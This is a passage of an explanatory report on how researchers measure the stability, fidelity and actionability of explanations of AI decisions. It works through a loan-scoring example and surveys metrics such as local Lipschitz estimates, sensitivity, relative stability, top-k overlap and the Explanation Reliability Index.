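# Stability, fidelity and actionability: how explanations of AI decisions are measured

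## What are stability, fidelity and actionability of an explanation?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show why an AI system produced a given output. It is needed because a modern model may combine millions of internal values, and even the engineers who built it cannot tell from those values why it produced an output. An explanation method produces something a person can inspect, such as a list of weighted features or a highlighted phrase. The explanation may or may not be good, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure its quality.

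Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the model changes slightly. Fidelity, which papers also call "faithfulness" or "correctness", is how closely an explanation matches the way the model produces its output. Actionability is how well an explanation enables a particular person to make a decision or take a step that works.

Most of this work concerns one decision at a time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes explaining why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application from explaining the patterns the model follows in general. Scientists looking for new knowledge often want the general patterns, while a rejected applicant wants the reason for that one decision.

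### What an explanation can look like

A model usually gives the output being explained a number, such as the probability of the class it predicts. This report calls that number the score. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the score. LIME and SHAP are two attribution methods that come up often.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attribution. The sum is a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, often only near a single input.

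*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average score, with no feature known, then reveals the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. A feature's effect can depend on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

Averaging is needed because a feature's credit can depend on the order in which features are revealed. Suppose a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and a hidden feature counts as 0. The feature revealed second raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. The zeros are a reference input, meaning the values that stand in for hidden features. Image researchers often use a black picture for this purpose.

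A rationale explains a prediction by giving part of the input as the reason, without numbers. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model to pick out short pieces of text that are enough to produce the same prediction as the full text. In their example, a drinker gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". It leaves out the rest of the review, including a passage on the aroma.

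A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people act as well as understand, and they pointed out that a lender can give a counterfactual explanation without disclosing how its model works.

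### One refused loan

The differences are easier to see in a model simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose a bank scores each applicant as 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, with income and debt in arbitrary units, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2 scores 6 − 6 − 1 = −1, so the bank refuses her.

To attribute that score, compare her with a reference applicant whom the bank approved, with income 4 and debt 1. His score is 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, so the gap to explain is −5. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee show that (if the features are independent of one another) each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Putting the reference applicant in place of the average gives:

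| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Reference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Debt | −3 | 2 | 1 | −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 |
| Total | | | | −5 |

Debt accounts for more of the gap than income does. A counterfactual for the same refusal is that with income 3.5 and the same debt, her score would be 7 − 6 − 1 = 0 and the bank would approve her. Cutting her debt to about 1.67 would also get her approved. The attribution explains the full five-point gap between her score and a comfortable approval, although she needs only one more point to be approved.

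Fidelity is easy to check here because the formula is known. Replacing the applicant's debt with the reference value of 1 raises her score from −1 to 2, a change of 3, as the attribution implies. A rival attribution that assigns −5 to income and nothing to debt adds up to the right total, but its fidelity is poor because replacing her income with the reference value raises the score by only 2, rather than the 5 it implies. The formal tests of fidelity build on replacements of this kind.

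An explanation is stable if it changes little when the applicant's data change slightly. With income 3.1, her contributions become −1.8 and −3, which is nearly the same explanation. A method that ranked income above debt after this change would be unstable. Explanations can also vary with the random seed. LIME samples its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can return different weights. Formal stability measures quantify how much the explanation changes.

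Actionability depends on the circumstances of the person the decision affects. The explanation "Income 3.5" helps someone who can earn more, but not someone who lives on a fixed pension. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the changes a person can realistically make to get a better decision.

Definitions of actionability differ in strictness. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) defines it as the ability to support practical action. From interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, it catalogues 60 actions that they would take or want to take with information from an AI system. Some of these are changes of mind. For example, one doctor said that seeing a list of the model's variables would mean trusting the application more. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to research findings about models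 and counts only decisions that people would not have made without those findings. It also grades proposed actions on how precisely they are specified and whether they have been shown to work. This last criterion is the hardest to meet, since interviews don't show whether the actions people describe would succeed.

### Who needs which property

The applicant mostly wants actionability, but she also relies on stability and fidelity without noticing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that people tend to assume an explanation for one case also holds for similar cases. If her debt has changed slightly by the time she reapplies, advice from an unstable method may no longer apply. Without fidelity, the listed features may not affect the score, and she could spend a year fixing something irrelevant.

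A developer wants to find and repair faults. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME indicated that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The fix is to clean the data, which is worth doing only if the explanation has fidelity, meaning that the classifier really did depend on those words.

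An auditor checks whether a system meets some standard, for example that a hiring model does not rely on a protected attribute such as sex. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar of researchers in the field, Stumpf, Teso and Daly put fidelity and stability among the most important criteria for explanations used in audits, along with whether the explanations cover enough cases and whether the auditor actually understands the system. An explanation with low fidelity could hide the fault the auditor is looking for. In their hiring example, they expect counterfactual explanations to serve the job applicant, and feature contributions to serve the hiring manager and the watchdog.

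### Convincing and true

Suppose the bank had told the applicant in its letter that it turned her down because of her short employment history. She might well believe this, since lenders do consider employment history, but the formula has no term for it. The explanation would have no fidelity but high plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it matches the model.

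Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a persuasive explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the model's reasons. If the account is false, its persuasiveness makes it more harmful.

They also describe an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. The highlights are therefore actionable by the definition above, but they have no connection with how the system reached its answers. This means a good result in a user study is not evidence of fidelity.

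Some definitions don't require an explanation to describe the model's workings. In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, whatever process led to it. He called an explanation "faithful" if the model itself accepts the facts and inferences in the argument. That may be what a student wants from a tutoring system, but it would not satisfy the hiring auditor, who needs to know what the model did with the candidate's sex.

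### A tangle of names

The original papers use these terms inconsistently. Timo Speith, another speaker at the seminar, counted nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. Subhash and colleagues note that some papers use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity". Jacovi and Goldberg found that fidelity is also called "accountability", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy", among other things.

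"Fidelity" also has a narrower meaning, the share of cases in which a surrogate model reaches the same decision as the original. This measure can mislead. If every heavily indebted applicant in the bank's files also had a low income, a surrogate that used only income could match every past decision and still miss the role of debt.

Some of the confusion between stability and fidelity reflects a real disagreement. Some researchers treat instability as a sign of low fidelity, reasoning that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have reached them in similar ways. Subhash and colleagues separate the two, noting that an explanation's stability depends partly on how sharply the model's output curves. If the model behaves very differently for two similar applicants, a faithful explanation has to change as well.

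### Computed scores and human tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation for explanations. At the most demanding level, real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, use the explanations in their actual work. At a less demanding level, people do a simplified task, such as forward simulation, in which they see an input and its explanation and must predict the model's output. The least demanding level involves no people and uses a computed proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when human experiments have already validated the proxy.

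Stability and fidelity can be computed, but actionability can be computed only in part. Code can be used to check that an income of 3.5 flips the bank's decision, but not whether this applicant can reach that income. Stumpf and colleagues would run the technical checks first, since little can be learned from a user study of an explanation that misdescribes the model. Passing those checks is not enough, though. Mansi and colleagues cite deployed systems that did well on computed measures and still gave doctors and teachers little to act on.

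Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers and found 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user test or human feedback. Of those, 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of all the papers collected. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that ran a study but didn't use the expected phrases in their abstracts. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. Even by that estimate, most methods have not been tested on people, and some of the 128 studies did little more than ask participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

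### Why there is no answer key

Explanations of a large neural network can't be graded in the obvious way, by comparing them with the correct explanation, because nobody has it. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who understood the model well enough to supply it would not need an explanation method. The comparison is nearly possible for the loan formula.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. One of its measures compares a model's rationales with the marked passages. DeYoung and colleagues caution that agreement shows plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on those passages. A true explanation of the newsgroup classifier, for example, would score badly on this measure, because no annotator would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism.

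Even with full access to the model, an attribution depends on the reference chosen. Suppose the refused applicant is instead compared with someone with income 2 and debt 1, who scores exactly 0. Debt still contributes −3, but income now contributes +2, because she earns more than the person she is compared with. Income used to count against her and now counts in her favour, although neither the formula nor the applicant has changed. Both attributions are right, each for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that when two methods disagree, which one is correct is usually an ill-posed question, and that studies should report the reference and the other choices behind each attribution.

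Fidelity therefore has to be tested indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use in 2020 relied on a few assumptions, including that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, and that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. These tests are better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one. An explanation is also simpler than the model it describes, so some input will always reveal a mismatch. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to measure how much fidelity a method has, on which tasks and for which inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

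## How is stability under small input changes measured?

To measure stability, a researcher changes the input slightly, runs the explanation method again and compares the two explanations. This is easier than measuring fidelity in one respect, because it doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The measures differ mainly in what they divide the difference between the two explanations by, and in whether they report the worst case or the average.

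### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, borrowed an idea from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the function is the explanation method, which takes an input x and returns an attribution E(x). The local Lipschitz estimate for x is the largest value of

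‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x. The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Distant inputs don't count, because there is no reason to expect two very different applicants to get the same explanation.

Suppose two inputs lie 0.02 apart, and a method gives them the attributions (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), which reverses the ranking of the two features. Each entry has moved by 0.4, so the attributions are √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 apart, and the ratio of this distance to the distance between the inputs is 0.57 / 0.02, or about 28. If the second attribution had been (0.59, 0.11), a change few readers would notice, the distance would be about 0.014 and the ratio about 0.7.

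For the bank's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, the largest ratio can be found without a search. One more unit of debt always changes debt's contribution by 3, and one more unit of income always changes income's contribution by 2, so the largest ratio is 3 for every applicant.

The definition assumes that inputs can change by small amounts, which isn't true of a yes/no answer or a category of offence. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the ball around x with the examples in the dataset within ε of x, and take the largest ratio among those. This version is trivial to compute because the dataset is finite, but it is weaker because it can only find instability between people in the data.

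For continuous data, finding the largest ratio requires a search. Most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so the search cannot follow a gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the ratios found so far to guess where a larger one may lie. Each guess requires a new explanation, so they allowed 200 function calls per input, and only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They searched a box, in which each feature can move by up to ε, because a box is easier to search than a ball.

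A limited search can miss the true maximum, so the published figures are lower bounds. If anything, the smaller search budget makes LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. However, some of LIME's variation comes from its random sampling rather than from the change in input, and only repeated runs on the same input can separate the two.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The study compared seven attribution methods with ε set to 0.1: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, and four methods that trace the score back through the network. Occlusion blanks out parts of an image and records the change in score. The simplest of the four tracing methods is the saliency map, which shows the gradient of the score, or how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

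For standard tabular datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests and tested only LIME and SHAP, which need no access to a model's internals. They used the sample-based version for COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, with about 600 test examples. For images, they used a handwritten-digit classifier and a ResNet (a deep image-recognition network) trained on photographs.

On two-feature toy data, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to an image of a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including those from LIME and occlusion, changed dramatically. Every method did poorly under the worst-case search, and LIME did worst. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result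 to the way it explains images, which is to highlight a few large patches of pixels.

In the best-known result, the search found an altered copy of a bull mastiff photograph that looks almost identical to the original. The network's probability for the correct breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were markedly different. This was a worst case, and computing the estimate on large photographs took so much computation that the study did it for only a few images. The example shows that such jumps exist but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

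### Maximum and average sensitivity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines maximum sensitivity as the largest distance ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ for any x′ within a radius r of x, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. It is at most the local Lipschitz estimate multiplied by r. For the first pair of attributions above, it is 0.57.

Maximum sensitivity omits the division because the ratio can become very large. Suppose the bank subtracts an extra 2 points for each unit of debt above 2, and explains its decisions with the gradient. The gradient for debt is −3 below the threshold and −5 above it. For an applicant 0.001 below the threshold, the ratio reaches about 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, and for an applicant 0.0001 below, it reaches 20,000. Maximum sensitivity is 2 for both applicants.

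Many neural networks have a large number of such kinks, because their ReLU units output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line after it. Sarpong and Commey note that in practice raw gradients fail even the weaker requirement of continuity, because they jump from one value to another.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum change in an explanation by drawing random nearby inputs and keeping the largest change they find. This is simpler than a directed search, but for an image with thousands of pixels, random draws will seldom include the input change that alters the explanation most.

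Yeh and colleagues' main remedy for instability was SmoothGrad, which averages the explanation over many noisy copies of the input. On handwritten digits, it cut the maximum sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23. On ImageNet photographs, with the gradients multiplied by the input, it cut maximum sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, maximum sensitivity stayed at 1.15, although they say the improvement held on every dataset. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 1.448 for plain gradients and 0.735 for SmoothGrad.

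Without the division, the result depends on the radius and on the scale of the attributions. Doubling every attribution doubles the maximum sensitivity, even though the explanation means the same thing. Later papers correct for this in different ways under the same name. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales each attribution to length 1 and then takes the largest change in any single feature. *FRInGe* (2026) also scales to length 1 but divides by the size of the input change, which brings back the Lipschitz ratio. The first pair of attributions scores 0.57 by the original formula, 0.76 by the 2022 formula and 49 by the *FRInGe* formula, so "max sensitivity" figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

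Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation across the sampled input changes, rather than the largest. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, reports both the mean and the largest change. The mean describes what a typical user would see but can hide a rare failure.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed both average and maximum sensitivity on 32 datasets. They compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in score. They tested each explanation with 20 small random changes to the input. In one group of cases that every model got wrong, feature ablation's average sensitivity never exceeded 0.862, while its maximum sensitivity reached 72.610.

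The contrast is evidence that averages can mislead, but the two columns cannot come from the same 20 changes measured on the same scale, because a single change of 72.6 among 20 would by itself raise the average to 3.6. Elsewhere in the results, LIME's mean maximum (0.132) is slightly lower than its mean average (0.134), which is impossible if both were computed from the same draws. Separate random draws for each measure would explain both inconsistencies. The error is so rare that the results depend heavily on which draw includes it.

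LIME was also the most stable method in this benchmark, although it was among the least stable in the 2018 study. The two studies used different tasks, settings and formulas, so neither result establishes how stable LIME is in general.

### Dividing by the change in the model

All of these measures treat a change in the explanation as a fault, even when a faithful explanation would have to change. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They trained a small network on toy data and found that some altered inputs kept the same predicted class but moved the network's internal values close to those typical of the other class, which means the network was reaching the same prediction through a different computation.

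They propose three measures. All three start from the percentage change in each feature's attribution and take the worst case among nearby inputs that keep the same predicted class.

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the values of a hidden layer, so it needs access to the model's internals.
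- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. A small floor on the divisor prevents division by zero.

In the first worked pair, the first attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a relative change of 0.67, and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a relative change of 4. The combined change is about 4.06. Relative output stability divides this by the change in the logit, so it is about 41 if the logit moved by 0.1 between the two inputs and about 2 if it moved by 2. The second value is lower because the model's behaviour changed more, so the explanation could be expected to change too.

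Both attributions in the example moved by the same amount, but the one that began near zero accounts for almost all of the result. This is a weakness of the measure because, in a model with hundreds of features, many attributions are close to zero, and trivial changes in them can outweigh a change in the features that matter.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three datasets: German credit records, COMPAS, and US census data on income. They generated 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that relative input stability cannot exceed relative representation stability multiplied by a factor for how strongly the first layer can amplify differences. This bound was on average 233% higher than the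 measured value, so it is loose, although they call it tight.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take the same objection further. In one demonstration, they added noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, and the model misclassified about half of the altered copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. A stability test that used all those copies would compare explanations of different answers.

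Requiring the predicted class to stay the same removes such cases, but Kiourti and colleagues argue that weak models still distort the scores. They trained a good and a bad model on each of three image datasets and ranked the explanation methods by an existing sensitivity measure. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came last for the good model and fourth for the bad one.

Their alternative measures the average change in the explanation over inputs that look alike and receive similar logits. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces those inputs. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for good and bad models. They wanted this result, but it is not obvious that the order should be the same, since a method may be more stable on one model than on another. They also counted logits as similar when they differed by as much as 5, which is a loose threshold.

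*There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a measure based on the same principle, Local Surrogate Stability, which penalises a change in the explanation only when the model's behaviour has not changed.

### Overlap of the top features

People reading an explanation often look only at the first few features, so Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, counted how many of the k most important features remain in the top k after the input changes. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) also favors counting because software nearly always rescales saliency maps before displaying them, so the absolute sizes mean little. The same paper guarantees that, for a smoothed saliency map, a minimum number of top features stay in the top k under any input change up to a given size, provided the gap between certain ranks is wide enough.

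The overlap is not divided by anything. It can describe a typical case or a worst case, depending on how the researcher picks the altered input. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel of 512 photographs up or down by 8 brightness levels. For all three methods tested, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

The overall shape of the maps changed little despite the large drop in overlap. Importance had moved between neighbouring pixels, so a viewer would still have seen the same region highlighted. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the map's centre of mass moved matched people's impression of change better than the overlap did.

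Top-k overlap can miss a large change in an attribution or exaggerate a small one. With k = 1, an attribution that goes from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.11, 0.10) keeps its top feature, although that feature has lost most of its weight. One that goes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) gets a different top feature, although each weight has changed by only 0.02.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the top five features before and after one small random change to a tabular input, using the Jaccard index. The index is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. LIME averaged 0.878 over 18 combinations of dataset and model, but scored only 0.311 on a forest-cover dataset with a simple neural network.

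One of the six datasets, on car evaluation, also inflates the average because it has only six features. Any two lists of five of those features must share at least four, so the index cannot fall below 0.67, and random lists would average about 0.72. CALIME, a variant of LIME, was by far the least stable method in the study, with an average of 0.435, yet it scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on this dataset. Interpreting an overlap score therefore requires knowing k, the number of features and the score expected by chance.

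### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures stability with the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), defined as 1 / (1 + drift). Drift is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, ordinary changes. The ERI is 1 when there is no drift, 0.5 when drift is 1, and close to 0 when drift is very large.

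ERI-S is the version for input noise. Others cover adding duplicate features (ERI-R), retraining the model (ERI-M), population shifts (ERI-D) and successive moments in a time series (ERI-T). All of them describe the average case, on the grounds that users mostly face everyday noise rather than inputs chosen to cause problems. None divides by the size of the input change, so more noise will generally lower the index. Multiplying every attribution by ten will generally lower it too.

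The accompanying benchmark covers brain recordings (EEG), smartphone data on physical activity, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10. These are the drifts under input noise for three of the methods, with the resulting ERI-S in brackets:

| Method | EEG | Physical activity | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.997 (0.50) | 0.997 (0.50) | 0.998 (0.50) |
| SHAP | 0.949 (0.51) | 0.755 (0.57) | 0.977 (0.51) |
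| Random attributions | 7.066 (0.12) | 32.556 (0.03) | 6.356 (0.14) |

Real explanation methods score clearly better than random numbers, but they are hard to tell apart from one another, and a score of 0.50 has no clear meaning. Integrated gradients scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10, but Sengupta and colleagues warn that drift on images is not directly comparable with drift on other kinds of data.

Other parts of the benchmark are less trustworthy. MCIR, a method developed by the same group, has a drift of exactly zero everywhere, which is true by construction according to a note. The entries for two statistical baselines are not measured drifts. SHAP has a drift of −0.2885 in one retraining test, but an average distance cannot be negative, and this value would put the index above its maximum. On the EEG data, random attributions drifted by only 0.0042 over time, less than SHAP (0.0121) or integrated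 gradients (0.0236), so ERI-T would rate them as more reliable than either method.

The index is useful mainly because it uses only everyday changes and scores different kinds of change separately. Like the other measures, it gives the highest score to an explanation that never changes, whatever the model does.

### Why no score counts as "stable" in general

Here are the two worked pairs under each measure, using only the one altered input. In both pairs, the inputs are (1, 1) and (1.02, 1), the logit changes by 0.1, and the first attribution is (0.6, 0.1).

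| Measure | Divides by | Case reported | Changes to (0.2, 0.5) | Changes to (0.59, 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Change in input | Worst | 28 | 0.7 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Nothing | Worst | 0.57 | 0.014 |
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in input | Worst | 203 | 5.1 |
| Relative output stability | Change in logits | Worst | 41 | 1.0 |
| Top-1 overlap | Nothing | Depends on the test | 0 | 1 |
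| ERI-S | Nothing | Average | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Every measure separates the two cases, but no single cut-off could work for all the measures, and none of them has a natural cut-off of its own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state that their ratio has no single ideal value, and they use it only to compare methods. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Alvarez-Melis, according to which the ratio should be close to 1, but the bank's formula shows why 1 is not special. The ratio is 3 when the formula is explained by contributions and 0 when it is explained by its weights, which are the same for everyone. Both explanations describe the formula exactly. If the bank recorded debt in units a tenth of the size, the ratio for contributions would drop to 2 with no change in the lending policy.

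The test settings also matter. The studies above used radii from 0.02 to 0.1 and from one to 500 altered inputs. Researchers also choose how to alter the inputs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study of SHAP that ran separate tests for shuffling values, inserting medians and adding random noise.

The desirable amount of stability also depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. A developer debugging it wants the explanation to include the noise, even if that makes the explanation unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the pictured object needs the features the model uses consistently, and may reasonably ask for an explanation that is more stable than the model.

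Comparing scores is safer than relying on absolute scores, provided that the model, data, radius and scaling stay the same. Scoring a random explanation also helps to show what a bad score looks like. A particular use often allows a more concrete test. The refused applicant was told that debt (−3) counted against her more than income (−2). If her income and debt could each be wrong by up to 0.1, the ranking comes closest to changing when both are 0.1 lower, which gives −2.7 for debt and −2.2 for income. Debt still comes first, so errors of that size cannot change the main reason she was given.

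## Why do explanations change when predictions do not?

An explanation can change for four main reasons even when the prediction does not. The explainer may sample at random, the model's output may curve sharply near the input, several features may carry the same information, or someone may have retrained the model. Only some of these causes are faults of the explainer, and the four need different remedies.

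### Random sampling inside the explainer

An exact SHAP value requires the model's score with every possible subset of the other features hidden. With 20 features, that means 524,288 subsets for each feature, so the versions of SHAP that work on any model sample the subsets instead. They also fill in hidden features with values from a random sample of real records, called the background data, which can differ between runs.

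For the bank's formula, a new background sample alone can change the main reason for the refusal. Against background records that average income 4 and debt 1, the applicant's contributions are −2 for income and −3 for debt, as before. If the next sample averages income 4.3 and debt 1.2, income contributes 2 × (3 − 4.3) = −2.6 and debt contributes −3 × (2 − 1.2) = −2.4. Her score is −1 and the gap to explain is −5 in both runs, but the main reason is now income instead of debt.

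*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, trained on German credit records, that confidently refused one applicant. In one SHAP run, her top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run for the same decision, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

Hwang and colleagues measured how common such changes are by running SHAP five times per case with 100 background records, a size the official SHAP tutorials often use. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On the German data, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs, so the refused applicant was an unusual case there. The straight-line distance between explanations was rarely large enough to look alarming, even where the rankings changed.

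Conti, Parafita and Brando define a measure called k-stability in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run the explainer 50 times on one input and estimate a smooth distribution curve for each feature's attributions. To find the distance between two features, they divide the area their curves share by the total area the curves cover together, then subtract the result from 1. The distance is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. The value of k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least 0.9 apart.

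If the attributions follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose three features average 0.50, 0.30 and 0.26, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top two are 4 standard deviations apart, but the second and third are only 0.8 standard deviations apart, so k = 2. Even so, the third feature could easily overtake the second. A variant for groups prevents this by requiring every feature in the group to be well separated from every feature outside it.

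The experiment compared LIME, SHAP, random numbers and DiCE, which derives its attributions from counterfactual explanations. It used 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. These are the results for a random forest, with ties counting for both sides:

| Share of cases | Churn | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's k at least as high as LIME's | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
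| LIME's k at least as high as SHAP's | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| DiCE's k at least as high as LIME's | 20% | 30% | 32% | 18% |
| DiCE's k no higher than that of random numbers | 96% | 34% | 64% | 82% |

SHAP was the most stable method, and DiCE was often no better than random numbers. The ranking was the same for three other types of model. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP returned nearly identical attributions in every run, which seems to contradict the 42.9% figure. The settings probably explain the difference. Conti and colleagues describe a single background dataset and a large number of samples, while Hwang and colleagues drew new background records for every run.

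Like the measures for input changes, k gives a good score to made-up numbers that never change. Hwang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they replaced the background records with a few cluster averages. Repeated runs then agreed much better, but on the larger credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the explanations had a clearly different top three than with the full background data.

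### Sharp curves in the model

Gradient explanations show the slope of the score, which can change a lot while the score barely moves. If the bank added a ripple, 0.01 × sin(300 × income), to its formula, no applicant's score would change by more than 0.01. But the slope for income would change from 2 to 2 + 3 × cos(300 × income), which can fall from 5 to −1 when income rises by about 0.01. The bank could then tell one applicant that more income would raise her score a lot, and tell another with almost the same income that more would lower it.

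Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. In a ReLU network, it is concentrated in the kinks where one straight piece meets the next. Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a tiny step across a kink can completely change the gradient's direction. They then searched for such steps in photographs by making up to 300 small adjustments to an image, each chosen to change the explanation as much as possible. They kept only results with the same predicted class, and no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels.

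The search could lower the importance scores of the most important pixels, shift the centre of the highlighted area or concentrate importance in a chosen region. It worked against plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. Ghorbani and colleagues warned that someone could use such an image to mislead a doctor who uses the highlighted area to decide where to take a biopsy.

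A 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attributed the problem to geometry. It proposed replacing ReLU with softplus, which rounds off ReLU's kink, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026).

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the role of curvature by training the same image network in several ways. For each image, they searched for a small change that turned the explanation as far as possible while leaving the output nearly the same. Their sensitivity measure is 0 if the explanation keeps its direction and 2 if it reverses. Ordinary training gave an average of 0.61, with a wide spread, and a method meant to produce a flatter model gave 0.10. This result fits the theory, but the flatter model was also more accurate, so curvature was not the only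 difference.

### Features that carry the same information

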